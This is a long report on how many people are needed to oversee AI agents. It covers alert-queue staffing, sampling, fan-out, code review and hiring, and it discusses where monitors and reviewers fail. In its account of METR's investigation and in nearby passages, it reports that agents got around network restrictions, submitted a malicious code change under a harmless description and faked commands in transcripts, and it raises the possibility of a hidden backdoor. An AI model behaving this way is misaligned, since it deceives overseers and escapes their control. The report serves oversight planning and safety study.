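A company can calculate how many people it needs to read alerts using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, which call centres use to plan their staffing. Alerts, like calls, arrive at unpredictable times, and some take much longer to handle than others. The calculation has four steps: estimate the workload, work out how many reviewers must be on duty to respond in time, convert that into a number of employees, and add the work that reviewers do away from the queue.

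### Step one: the workload

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, makes a realistic example possible. It covers the oversight of agents that do research and engineering inside the company. Anthropic's most-used internal platform was running about 30,000 of these agents at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

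Suppose these agents produce one alert for a person to read every 1,000 agent-hours, where an agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. They would then produce 30 alerts an hour. Suppose also that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert. Both assumptions are illustrative.

The offered load is the average number of reviewers that this work keeps busy:

a = λ × h

Here a is the offered load, λ (lambda) is the number of alerts per hour, and h is the number of hours a reviewer spends on each one. If there are 30 alerts per hour and each takes a sixth of an hour to review, the offered load is 5.

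Five reviewers on duty would not be enough, though. Alerts arrive unevenly, and a reviewer who has nothing to read at 3 p.m. can't use that time to read the alerts that arrive at 4 p.m. With exactly five reviewers, the queue would tend to keep growing. The company needs some spare reviewers, and the second step is to calculate how many.

The workload can also change quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers can work faster than people and so produce more experiments, code and decisions that need review. The number of alerts could therefore rise even if the number of agents stayed at 30,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, handled about one billion saved code changes in 2025 and was handling 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. That is about 14 times the 2025 rate.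 A company whose alerts grew that fast would need to redo its calculation every month or two.

### Step two: reviewers on duty

The usual tool for this step is the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang. It gives the chance that an alert has to wait because every reviewer is busy. The formula adds up two quantities:

F = the sum of a^k / k! for every whole number k from 0 to N − 1

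B = (a^N / N!) × N / (N − a)

N is the number of seats, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. F represents all the situations in which at least one reviewer is free, and B all those in which every reviewer is busy. The chance that an alert has to wait, C, is the busy situations' share of the total:

C = B / (F + B)

A company will usually care less about whether an alert waits than about how long. The chance that a reviewer starts on an alert within a target time t is:

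1 − C × e^(−(N − a) × t / h)

The number e is about 2.718, and t and h must be in the same units. The important term is N − a, the number of spare seats, because a queue clears faster when there are more of them.

With an offered load of 5, ten minutes per alert and a target of five minutes, reviewers in six seats answer about 64 percent of alerts in time. Seven seats raise this to about 88 percent, eight to about 96 percent and nine to about 99 percent, so each added seat helps less than the one before. The rest of the example uses eight seats, although a company could reasonably choose seven if its alerts were rarely urgent.

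The right target for response time depends on what the agent is doing while the alert waits. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic checks agents' actions before they happen and reviews their activity again later. If an action has been blocked, a slow review mostly delays the company's work. But if the agent has already acted and is still running, it can do more harm before a reviewer responds. The five-minute target is also an assumption, and it covers only the wait before a reviewer starts reading. She then needs ten minutes to finish.

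With eight seats and a load of 5, an average of three reviewers have no alert to handle. Removing two seats to save money would lower the share of alerts answered in time from 96 percent to 64 percent.

There is a shortcut for anyone who doesn't want to calculate factorials. The square-root rule sets the number of seats at:

N = a + β × √a

*Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) gives this rule for call centres, where the multiplier β (beta) is larger when the company wants faster service. If β is 1, an offered load of 5 needs 7.2 seats, which rounds up to 8. A load of 50 needs about 57, and a load of 500 needs about 522. With the same β, roughly a quarter of the alerts sent to a large team would have to wait, most of them briefly.

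*Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) explains that the rule is an approximation that works well once the system is large enough. Large teams are also more efficient, because random peaks and lulls partly cancel out when there are more alerts. Under the rule, the spare seats come to 45 percent of the load when the load is 5, but only 14 percent when it is 50.

Because of the same effect, dividing a team increases the number of seats needed for the same amount of work. Suppose half the alerts concern computer security and half concern biology, and no reviewer can handle both. Eight seats become two teams of four, each with a load of 2.5, and the share of alerts answered within five minutes falls from 96 percent to 85 percent. To return to 96 percent, each team needs five seats, for a total of ten.

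### Step three: employees per seat

AI agents can run through all 168 hours of the week. A reviewer on a 40-hour contract provides fewer than 40 hours of cover because of holidays, illness, meetings and handovers between shifts. If these take up the equivalent of 45 working days a year, she provides about 33 hours of cover in an average week. Staffing one review position around the clock therefore takes about 5.1 full-time equivalents (168 divided by 33).

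Eight seats therefore need about 41 FTE. Seven need about 36, so the improvement from 88 to 96 percent costs five full-time employees.

The result depends on working conditions. With a 35-hour contract and the same proportion of time lost, each seat needs about 5.8 FTE and the team grows to 47. A company could need fewer staff if it had fewer seats at night, but only if fewer alerts arrive then. Agents that keep working after the engineers go home may produce almost as many alerts at night as during the day.

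### Step four: work away from the queue

The 41 FTE only cover the reading of alerts. Reviewers also need training, somebody should check their decisions, and serious alerts lead to investigations.

If reviewers spend a tenth of their productive hours on training, the company needs about 45 FTE to keep the same eight seats filled. Checking reviewers' decisions may not require more staff. Eight seats would handle about 5,040 alerts a week, and giving one in twenty a second reading would take 42 hours. Reviewers have a combined total of about 500 hours a week between alerts, and they can drop a second reading when a new alert arrives.

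Investigations are harder to fit in, because an investigator can't stop every few minutes. Suppose one alert in 500 leads to an investigation that takes 40 hours of work. That makes about ten investigations a week, which would need another 12 FTE and bring the total to 57. If it were one alert in 100, investigations would need 61 FTE, more than all the reading. The company would also have to find people with the skills to investigate.

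The number of investigations per alert may therefore matter more than the choice between seven and eight seats, and that number is very hard to predict. A company that has just started monitoring its agents could begin with a generous estimate and correct it after a few months of records.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The first row of the table shows the cheaper option of seven seats. The other rows show the seats and staff needed to answer about 96 percent of alerts within five minutes. The FTE figures cover reading only. The last row replaces the assumed 30 alerts an hour with the number of cases that Anthropic sends to people.

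| Case | Alerts per hour | Time per alert | Offered load | Seats | Answered within 5 minutes | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example, seven seats | 30 | 10 minutes | 5 | 7 | 88% | 36 |
| Basic example, eight seats | 30 | 10 minutes | 5 | 8 | 96% | 41 |
| Ten times as many alerts | 300 | 10 minutes | 50 | 55 | 97% | 280 |
| Hour-long alerts | 30 | 1 hour | 30 | 39 | 96% | 199 |
| Anthropic's reported cases | 0.3 | 10 minutes (assumed) | 0.05 | 1 | 97% | 5 |

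Ten times as many alerts require a little under seven times as many reviewers, because large teams are more efficient. The square-root rule gives 57 seats rather than 55 because, with β at 1, it limits how many alerts have to wait at all. The five-minute target allows short waits, and a large team clears a queue quickly.

If each alert takes an hour to review, the workload grows sixfold and the staff needed grows almost fivefold. Reviews could easily take that long. An alert about a single command may take a few minutes to read, but one about an agent that has worked for two days may require the reviewer to reconstruct what it was trying to do.

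The last row is based on Anthropic's disclosures. Mint reports that each week Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. That is about one case every three hours, or about a hundredth of the alerts in the basic example.

Mint doesn't report how long each case takes to review. At ten minutes each, 50 cases a week would take just over eight hours to read. Covering one seat around the clock would still take five people, who would spend almost all of their time waiting. The company could reasonably give them other work, or accept a slower response and have someone read the cases during office hours. If each case took a full working day, reviewing all 50 would take about 12 FTE.

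If people had to read all 100,000 transcripts flagged each week, at ten minutes each, Anthropic would need about 505 FTE, even if the transcripts could wait as long as necessary. The staffing requirement depends mainly on how many transcripts the automated review removes first, which is 1,999 out of every 2,000. If one in every 1,000 removals were a mistake, the automated review would discard about 100 cases a week that a person should have seen, twice as many as people do see.

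It is also unclear whether 50 is the number of cases that need human review or the number that the available reviewers can handle. If a company sends its reviewers only the most serious cases and stops when they are busy, it will always appear from its records to have enough reviewers. To avoid this, it would have to count the cases that fell just below the cut-off and have someone read a few of them.

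Anthropic's other monitoring figure is close to the assumed 30 alerts an hour. Its system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions, or about 29 an hour. If a person had to check each one within five minutes, the eight seats in the basic example would be about right. But Mint doesn't report that people check them, and an agent that tries something else after a block may not need anyone's attention.

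### Why reading records at random finds so little

A company could also have people read a random sample of everything the agents do, including actions that raised no alert. This would be a useful check on the monitors, which can miss things. The company would need to work out how large the sample must be.

Let p be the share of records that contain serious misbehaviour and n the number of records that people read. The chance that a single record is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one bad case is therefore:

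1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad record, reviewers need to read about 3/p records, where p is the fraction of records that are bad. If one record in 100 is bad, they need to read about 300. At ten minutes each, this takes 50 hours, so two people could do it in a week. If one record in 100,000 is bad, they need to read about 300,000, which takes 50,000 hours, or about 29 years of work for one person.

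Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic's system flags one or two of every 1,000 transcripts. If that comes to 100,000 a week, the company produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If one in 100,000 were seriously bad, there would be 500 to 1,000 such transcripts every week. Five full-time employees who together read 1,000 random transcripts a week would have only a 1 percent chance of seeing at least one in a given week, and about a 40 percent chance over a year.

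The formula also assumes that a reader recognises every bad record she reads. If she recognises only half of them, she must read twice as many records, 600,000 instead of 300,000.

So people can't find rare events by random sampling alone, but sampling works well for problems that are common within a particular group of records. For example, reviewers could read a random sample of 300 flagged transcripts that the automated review had removed. If the automated review were wrong about 1 percent of those it removed, the reviewers would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake that week, for the same 50 hours of work. If they found one, they would know that the automated review was discarding cases that people should see, perhaps as many as 1,000 a week.

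Finding no problems is also informative if the reviewers are good at spotting them. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen records and find them all harmless, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of its records is bad. With 50 million records a week, there could still be nearly 50,000 bad ones each week.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

Erlang C's simplifying assumptions suit telephone calls better than alerts. It assumes that there is only one type of call and one type of server, and that every caller waits until someone answers, as *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* explains. It also assumes that calls arrive independently, at a steady and known average rate.

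Alerts are often not independent, because one incident can raise many of them. Suppose that a group of agents sets off 60 alerts at once, on top of the usual 30 an hour. Eight reviewers can handle 48 alerts an hour, so after the usual ones they can reduce the backlog by only 18 an hour, and they need more than three hours to clear it. An unrelated alert that arrives halfway through may wait more than half an hour, even though, by the formula, 96 percent of alerts should wait less than five minutes.

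On the other hand, if a reviewer realises that all 60 alerts have the same cause, she can deal with them together in perhaps a quarter of an hour, and the calculation will have greatly overstated the work. The formula doesn't account for whether the software groups related alerts or whether the reviewer knows enough about the agents to see the connection, though both affect how long a burst takes to review.

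Not knowing the average rate causes a different problem, which is worse for large teams. Suppose the company planned for a load of 5 but gets 6 because its agents raise 20 percent more alerts than forecast. A team with eight seats will still answer 87 percent of alerts within five minutes. The larger team, with 55 seats, was designed for a load of 50, and the same error raises its load to 60. It cannot keep up, so the backlog grows by 30 alerts an hour until somebody adds reviewers or stops some of the agents. The large team is more efficient because it has proportionally fewer spare seats, but this also leaves it less able to absorb a forecasting error.

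A company that is unsure of its forecast can instead make the spare seats a fixed proportion of the load. With 25 percent extra, the large team would have 63 seats and could cope with a load of 60. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (2023) connects this linear rule with the square-root rule in one framework. For frontier agents, a linear rule seems safer to start with, since few companies have years of alert records and each new model may behave differently from the last. The extra seats cost much more in a large team, where going from 55 to 63 adds about 41 FTE, as many as the whole team in the basic example.

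Unlike a call centre, which can't easily prevent people from calling, the company could pause its agents whenever the queue of alerts exceeded a certain length. It could then employ fewer reviewers without leaving alerts unread, although its research would sometimes stop.

The most serious weakness of the calculation is that it measures reviewers' time but not the quality of their judgement. An alert counts as finished when the reviewer closes it, whether or not her decision was right. A queueing model counts OpenAI's handling of the 27 June alert as a success because responders dealt with it the same day. The model also assumes that a reviewer works as well in the eighth hour of a shift as in the first, which may not be true after reading forty harmless alerts in a row.

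This weakness can lead a company to cut staff for the wrong reason. Suppose reviewers under pressure start spending five minutes on each alert instead of ten. The offered load falls to 2.5, and by the formula five seats can now answer 99 percent of alerts within five minutes. The company could cut its team from 41 FTE to 25 and report a better response time. But the reviewers may have stopped reading each alert to the end, rather than become more skilled. Before cutting staff, the company would need to test whether reviewers still catch known cases of misbehaviour.

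## How much can one person oversee?

How many AI agents one person can oversee depends on how often they need her attention, how long she spends on each, and how well she still notices problems late in a shift. The driverless car company Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote assistant on duty. But its cars request help when they are unsure, and an agent that is doing something wrong usually doesn't. At one software company, AI doubled the workload of code reviewers, but the typical reviewer commented on no more changes than before.

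### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can supervise at once. It depends on how long a machine runs acceptably without attention (neglect time) and how long each intervention takes (interaction time).

Suppose a coding agent runs acceptably for 30 minutes before somebody has to check it, and each check takes 5 minutes. After checking the first agent, the operator has 30 minutes before it needs her again. She can check six others in that time, so she can supervise seven in total:

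fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the agents need the operator one after another and that she never rests. Real agents need attention at unpredictable times, so some have to wait while she deals with others. If those times vary as simple queueing models assume, each of the seven agents waits about eight minutes on average before every check. With four agents, the average wait is under three minutes, but the operator is busy only about half the time.

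A later version of the formula allows for this by adding the waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The waiting time includes any delay before the operator notices that an agent needs her. If the wait averages five minutes, the fan-out falls from seven to four. An agent in a queue doesn't take up the operator's time, so this version is better as a rule of thumb for avoiding long waits than as a measure of her workload.

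| Agent runs acceptably for | Each check takes | Average wait | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | None | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 |
| 2 hours | 5 minutes | None | 25 |
| 2 hours | 20 minutes | None | 7 |

The last two rows show why better agents don't automatically let one person supervise more of them. If an agent can work alone for two hours instead of 30 minutes and a check still takes 5 minutes, the fan-out rises to 25. But the agent has produced about four times as much work to check. If the check takes four times as long, the operator can still supervise only seven agents.

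Neglect time is also harder to measure for misbehaviour than for ordinary failure. A robot stuck against a wall obviously needs help, but an agent that has found a way around its network restrictions may carry on with its task, as OpenAI's agents did. A company that measures neglect time by how often its agents get stuck will overestimate how many of them one person can oversee. It would be safer to estimate how much harm an agent could do before the next check.

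### Attention over a shift

Like the queueing model, the fan-out formula assumes that people don't tire. Research on vigilance, which began with radar operators in the Second World War, suggests that they do. People who watch for occasional signals tend to miss more of them as time passes. People also tend to miss a larger share of the things they're searching for when those things are rare, partly because they get used to finding nothing.

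People who review alerts are likely to have both problems, since they read for hours and almost everything they read is harmless. But much of the research used simple displays or images, so the effects could be larger or smaller for someone reading an agent's written record.

Hiring more reviewers can shorten shifts, but the share of alerts that are real stays the same. If a company doubles its team, each reviewer sees a real case half as often. Planting records of known misbehaviour in the queue would let reviewers see misbehaviour more often, and would also test them. Suppose one alert in 200 is real and the company adds one planted case for every 20 alerts. Reviewers would see misbehaviour about ten times as often, for 5 percent more reading. If they caught 90 percent of the planted cases in the first two hours of a shift and 70 percent in the last two, the company would have good evidence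 for shorter shifts.

Driverless vehicle companies also have to keep people alert, because they employ remote staff to help vehicles in confusing situations. In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how they manage fatigue, and their answers varied widely. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour day and night shifts at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus a lunch break. Tesla's remote staff typically do 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch, for no more than five days in a row. Waymo lets its assistants log out when they are tired, and its software reassigns their work.

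None of these four companies told the senator how performance changes over a shift, so it isn't possible to say which rule works best. The number of extra staff a rule requires is easier to calculate. A reviewer who takes 10 minutes off after every 75 minutes of work is at her desk for 75 minutes out of every 85, so a company would need about 13 percent more staff to keep the same seats filled. That would increase the 41 full-time equivalents in the earlier eight-seat example to about 46.

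### Remote assistants for driverless cars

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That works out to about 43 cars per assistant. Waymo does not publish a ratio and declined to give one to a senator, calling it confidential.

The figure of 43 cars per assistant includes any that are parked or charging, so each assistant probably has fewer cars on the road. It is also based on the number of assistants on duty, not the number employed. If each of the 70 seats takes about 5.1 full-time equivalents to fill, as in the earlier staffing example, Waymo needs roughly 360 people, or one for every eight cars.

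The assistants can cover so many cars because they do very little for each one. They don't watch the cars continuously. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and an available assistant might suggest a path around an obstacle or check whether the car is clean. Helping usually takes seconds. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. Waymo said in its letter to the senator that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers.

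How many cars remote staff can cover also depends on what they are allowed to do, because someone who is steering one car can't safely help 42 others at the same time. Waymo's assistants cannot drive the cars. A specially trained team can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had done so only in training. Tesla allows its staff to take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

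By the fan-out formula, a Waymo assistant who spent 30 seconds on each request and never stopped working could help each of her 43 cars roughly once every 21 or 22 minutes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the cars need help, or whether 43 cars per assistant is generous staffing or barely enough.

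The ratio will probably change as Waymo grows. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites reporting that the company had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wants five times as many. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 467 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because software improvements have reduced requests per mile.

However, the requests that remain may take longer to answer. Motional, another driverless car company, told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. Its cars now handle most of these obstacles themselves, so people deal with a different mix of problems. If software takes over the easiest cases first, the workload will fall by less than the number of requests.

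Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are, and can make fewer robotaxis available, call in more people or move work to another centre. Making fewer robotaxis available is equivalent to pausing AI agents when the queue of alerts grows too long.

Waymo's ratio is most relevant to agents that stop and ask for help. Gaube and colleagues call this oversight "handover", in which a person takes over when an AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. They distinguish it from error detection, in which the person has to find the fault herself. A company whose agents can ask for help could reasonably use Waymo's experience to plan a help desk, but it would need separate staff or software to look for agents that misbehave without asking.

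Remote assistants can cause mistakes even though the car can reject their advice. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A reviewer who has a few seconds to approve an AI agent's next step could make a similar mistake, especially if the agent's own description of the situation is wrong.

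### Code review when AI writes the code

Software companies have more direct experience with people checking an AI's work. A developer who wants to change a program usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before somebody merges it into the main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal after ten months. By then, about 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

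The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

| Type of review | Share of changes before | Share of changes after | Approximate growth in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
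| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| Human approval without comment | 50% | 50% | 3.1 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9 times |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 14 times |

The last column is a rough calculation that combines the percentages with the growth in pull requests. People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

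Reviews with a written comment grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. He and colleagues found that as the workload doubled, the median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

This suggests that a company can't assume its existing staff will examine twice as much work with the same care. It doesn't prove that the reviews became careless, because a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to criticise. These reviewers were also developers with their own code to write, and a full-time reviewer could do far more than three reviews a month.

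After the company set its goal, AI-authored changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They also received about 9 percent more human comments. He and colleagues caution that the AI-authored changes may have been more complex in ways the adjustment missed.

Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight an organisation needs and the oversight it achieves. At this company the gap probably widened, unless AI-written code needed less human scrutiny or the automated reviewers were good enough to replace people. The company's figures don't show whether either was true.

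### What merge and revert rates can show

The merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepts, fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 percent, and so did the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. An executive who looked only at these two figures might conclude that the company had doubled its output without lowering quality.

The merge rate is weak evidence for that conclusion because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If they start approving changes they would once have questioned, the merge rate stays high even as the code gets worse.

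Reverts are more informative, since they record problems that someone noticed after the merge. If lax reviews had suddenly let through a lot of badly broken code, developers would probably have reverted more of it. He and colleagues also found that in the week or two after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. They interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

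But the revert rate can fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 reverts per developer had risen 1.4-fold and all pull requests per developer 1.8-fold, so reverts made up a smaller share of the total. Counting reverts also misses defects that nobody has found, and code that works today but will be difficult to maintain.

These gaps matter more for the oversight of frontier AI than for ordinary software quality. If an agent hid a backdoor to a company's systems in a code change, the program could still work perfectly, and nobody would have a reason to revert the change. Only a test that deliberately plants such changes could show whether reviewers would notice them.

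The study covers only one company, which gave its developers AI tools without spending limits. The study's figures on reviewing describe a trend, not the results of a controlled experiment. Other companies might hire more reviewers or slow down their developers. But pressure to approve changes quickly is probably common wherever managers count finished work but not careful reviews.

### How far automated monitors raise the limit

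Software can help people review faster. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average duration of a code review by about 23 percent. If reviewers were working for the whole duration of a review, each could review about 30 percent more changes. That would help, but not nearly enough to handle the doubled workload at the company He and colleagues studied.

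Monitors that filter which records a person sees can save much more time, since people never open most of the records. But they also create work, because someone has to tune the monitor when a new model behaves differently, check a sample of the records it filtered out for missed cases, and settle disputes when an engineer insists that a flagged agent was doing what she asked.

Suppose a company produces 1,200 records a week and each takes ten minutes to read, for a total of 200 hours. If a monitor passes on only 5 percent of them, reviewers can read those 60 records in 10 hours. They also spend 50 hours reading 300 of the records it filtered out, 20 hours tuning the monitor and 10 hours on ten disputed alerts. The total is 90 hours, so filtering out 95 percent of the records reduces the work by only 55 percent.

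The savings are larger at a company with more agents. With 12,000 records, reading the flagged ones takes 100 hours and the disputes take another 100. The sample and the tuning can still take 70 hours, so the total is 270 hours instead of the 2,000 needed without the monitor. The monitor lets each person oversee about seven times as much activity, compared with about twice as much at the smaller company. These numbers are illustrative and assume that flagged records take no longer to read than average ones. If they took 30 minutes each, the larger company would need 470 hours.

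A company may not spend the saved time on oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that automating routine work can free researchers to check what AI systems do, but that they could instead build more capable systems, which might need more oversight. They also warn that people who no longer write code or run experiments themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. A reviewer who has lost that knowledge might not see what is wrong with a record even if a monitor correctly flags it for her.

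Trade surveillance in US securities markets is an established use of software to check far more records than staff could read. FINRA, a private body that regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, uses algorithms to search reports of transactions across these markets for signs of manipulation.

This is possible partly because the reports have a standard format. A trade has a price, a quantity and a time, so a programmer can describe a suspicious pattern precisely. An agent's record mixes commands, computer output and ordinary language, and the agent may misbehave in a way nobody thought to describe. AI monitors can read such records, but their judgements are harder to check than a rule about prices and times. FINRA's experience therefore supports using software to scan everything, but it doesn't provide a ratio of records to staff that an AI company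 could copy.

Standardised data, such as a trading report, also doesn't show what a trader told her manager or how the manager came to accept a risky decision. Financial supervisors learn this by meeting a bank's staff and asking questions. An AI company's overseers would need to do the same with the engineers who set up the agents, and a better monitor would do little to shorten those conversations.

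## Which expertise is needed, and can it be hired?

Overseeing frontier AI takes people who understand how models behave, along with specialists in computer security, biology, auditing and law. People who can test the most advanced models are the hardest to hire. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, but it couldn't find as many researchers as it wanted. Experienced auditors and security specialists could do much of the other work, so the size of the shortage depends partly on which questions overseers have to answer.

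### Matching tasks to skills

| Task | Expertise needed | Easiest to combine with |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what a model can do | Programming, statistics, experience with frontier models | Reading agents' records after an incident |
| Protecting computers and models | Computer security | Incident response |
| Judging whether a model could help make a weapon | Laboratory biology or chemistry | Little else; each field needs its own specialist |
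| Reconstructing an incident | Digital forensics, knowledge of how agents behave | Security or model testing, rarely both |
| Checking whether controls work | IT and security auditing | Auditing the company's governance |
| Deciding whether a company broke the law | Regulation, legal investigation | Auditing the company's governance |
| Testing whether reviewers notice problems | Psychology, human-computer interaction | Designing tests of models |
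| Judging an AI system's work in a particular field | Experience in that field, such as medicine | Little else; each field needs its own specialist |

The last column is a judgement about which skills overlap. Someone who tests coding agents already reads long records of what the agents did, so she could also help reconstruct an incident. But she probably couldn't tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, because that takes laboratory experience. A body that checks for biological, chemical and cyber risks will usually need at least three specialists.

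Some pairs of jobs need separate people even when one person has both skills. An auditor can't impartially check a control that she designed. During an incident, a responder who is busy cutting off access has no time to read the agents' reasoning, so someone else has to.

The Institute for Law & AI has sorted the technical specialists that the US government would need in an AI emergency into eight groups:

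- foundational research and safety engineering
- model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses)
- interactions between multiple agents
- engineering, hardware and monitoring
- defence of models against attack
- security of the applications built on models
- data integrity and forensics
- systems safety and risk governance

It also lists the groups needed in each of seven imagined crises, such as the theft of a model that can design biological weapons. Model evaluators are on all seven lists and foundational researchers are on six. Two of the crises require six of the eight groups.

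These lists reflect expert opinion about events that haven't happened. They also leave out the biologists, lawyers and emergency managers who would work alongside the AI specialists. Because the typology is meant for emergencies, it is a poor guide to routine oversight, which needs more reviewers and auditors and fewer people who can analyze a model's internals.

Knowledge of the field where an AI system is used matters more in routine work. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans. A senior radiologist checks individual diagnoses, a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the system's performance, and a compliance officer can use patients' reports to require retraining. Only the radiologist needs to know how to read a scan. A frontier developer has customers in hundreds of fields and can't employ an expert in each, so the customers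 will have to provide most of this knowledge.

According to Gomez and colleagues, an audit of the model itself requires AI safety specialists, who are scarce. People with conventional IT and security auditing skills can do most of an audit of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logging and incident response. An audit of governance needs even less technical knowledge.

Model audits also go out of date fastest, because attackers find new ways around safeguards and developers release new models. The specialists who do these audits are the scarcest, yet they have to repeat their work most often. An oversight body with only five of them would do well to keep them on model testing and hire auditors for everything else.

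### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much a small team of specialists can do and what limits it. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had agreed with OpenAI on a two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August so it could answer questions and provide more data, for a total of six days. METR published the report on 26 August, four weeks after the first visit began.

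The team had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would total roughly a billion words, and one person reading full time would need nearly 40 years to finish them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and tried to check the agents' findings by hand, which was difficult because the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to highlight what was important.

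The analysis agents made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an attacking agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team had another agent review the case, and it suggested that the third agent might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was.

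METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. This is the investigators' opinion, since they had no group of human readers for comparison. But it suggests that AI can do much of an investigator's reading without replacing her judgement. If a company short of investigators hired cheaper staff to manage AI agents, it might get a report of the same length with more mistakes.

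There was also a conflict of interest, because the team analysed the attack using GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5 percent of the agents involved were running on. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

The investigators were experts in AI behaviour, but they also needed more time and more data to understand this particular group of agents. Messages on the board often mentioned "PHASEONE", which the investigators took to be a stage of one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

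Several things remained beyond their reach:

- They couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data.
- About 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked. The fakes they found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.
- The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

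Each of the excluded questions needs a different kind of expert. Tracing the behaviour to its origins in training requires foundational researchers with access to the training records, measuring the breach requires forensic specialists, and checking the fixes requires auditors. The Decoder reports that METR would want a full investigation to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

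### Why posts stay empty

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to become many times larger but couldn't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes this hiring problem as METR's most immediate concern.

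Low salaries don't seem to be the main cause. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies. The Russian business outlet Инк reported that OpenAI was advertising a safety research post at up to $445,000, which is less than METR's maximum of $503,000. Some METR posts may pay less than that maximum, since an undated advertisement gives a range of $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers.

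But salary is only part of what an AI company pays. Many AI experts hold shares or stock options, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, and a non-profit can't match these. Some researchers may also prefer jobs where they can build models or have better access to them. METR may also have a very high bar for hiring, in which case other organisations could find useful people among those it rejects.

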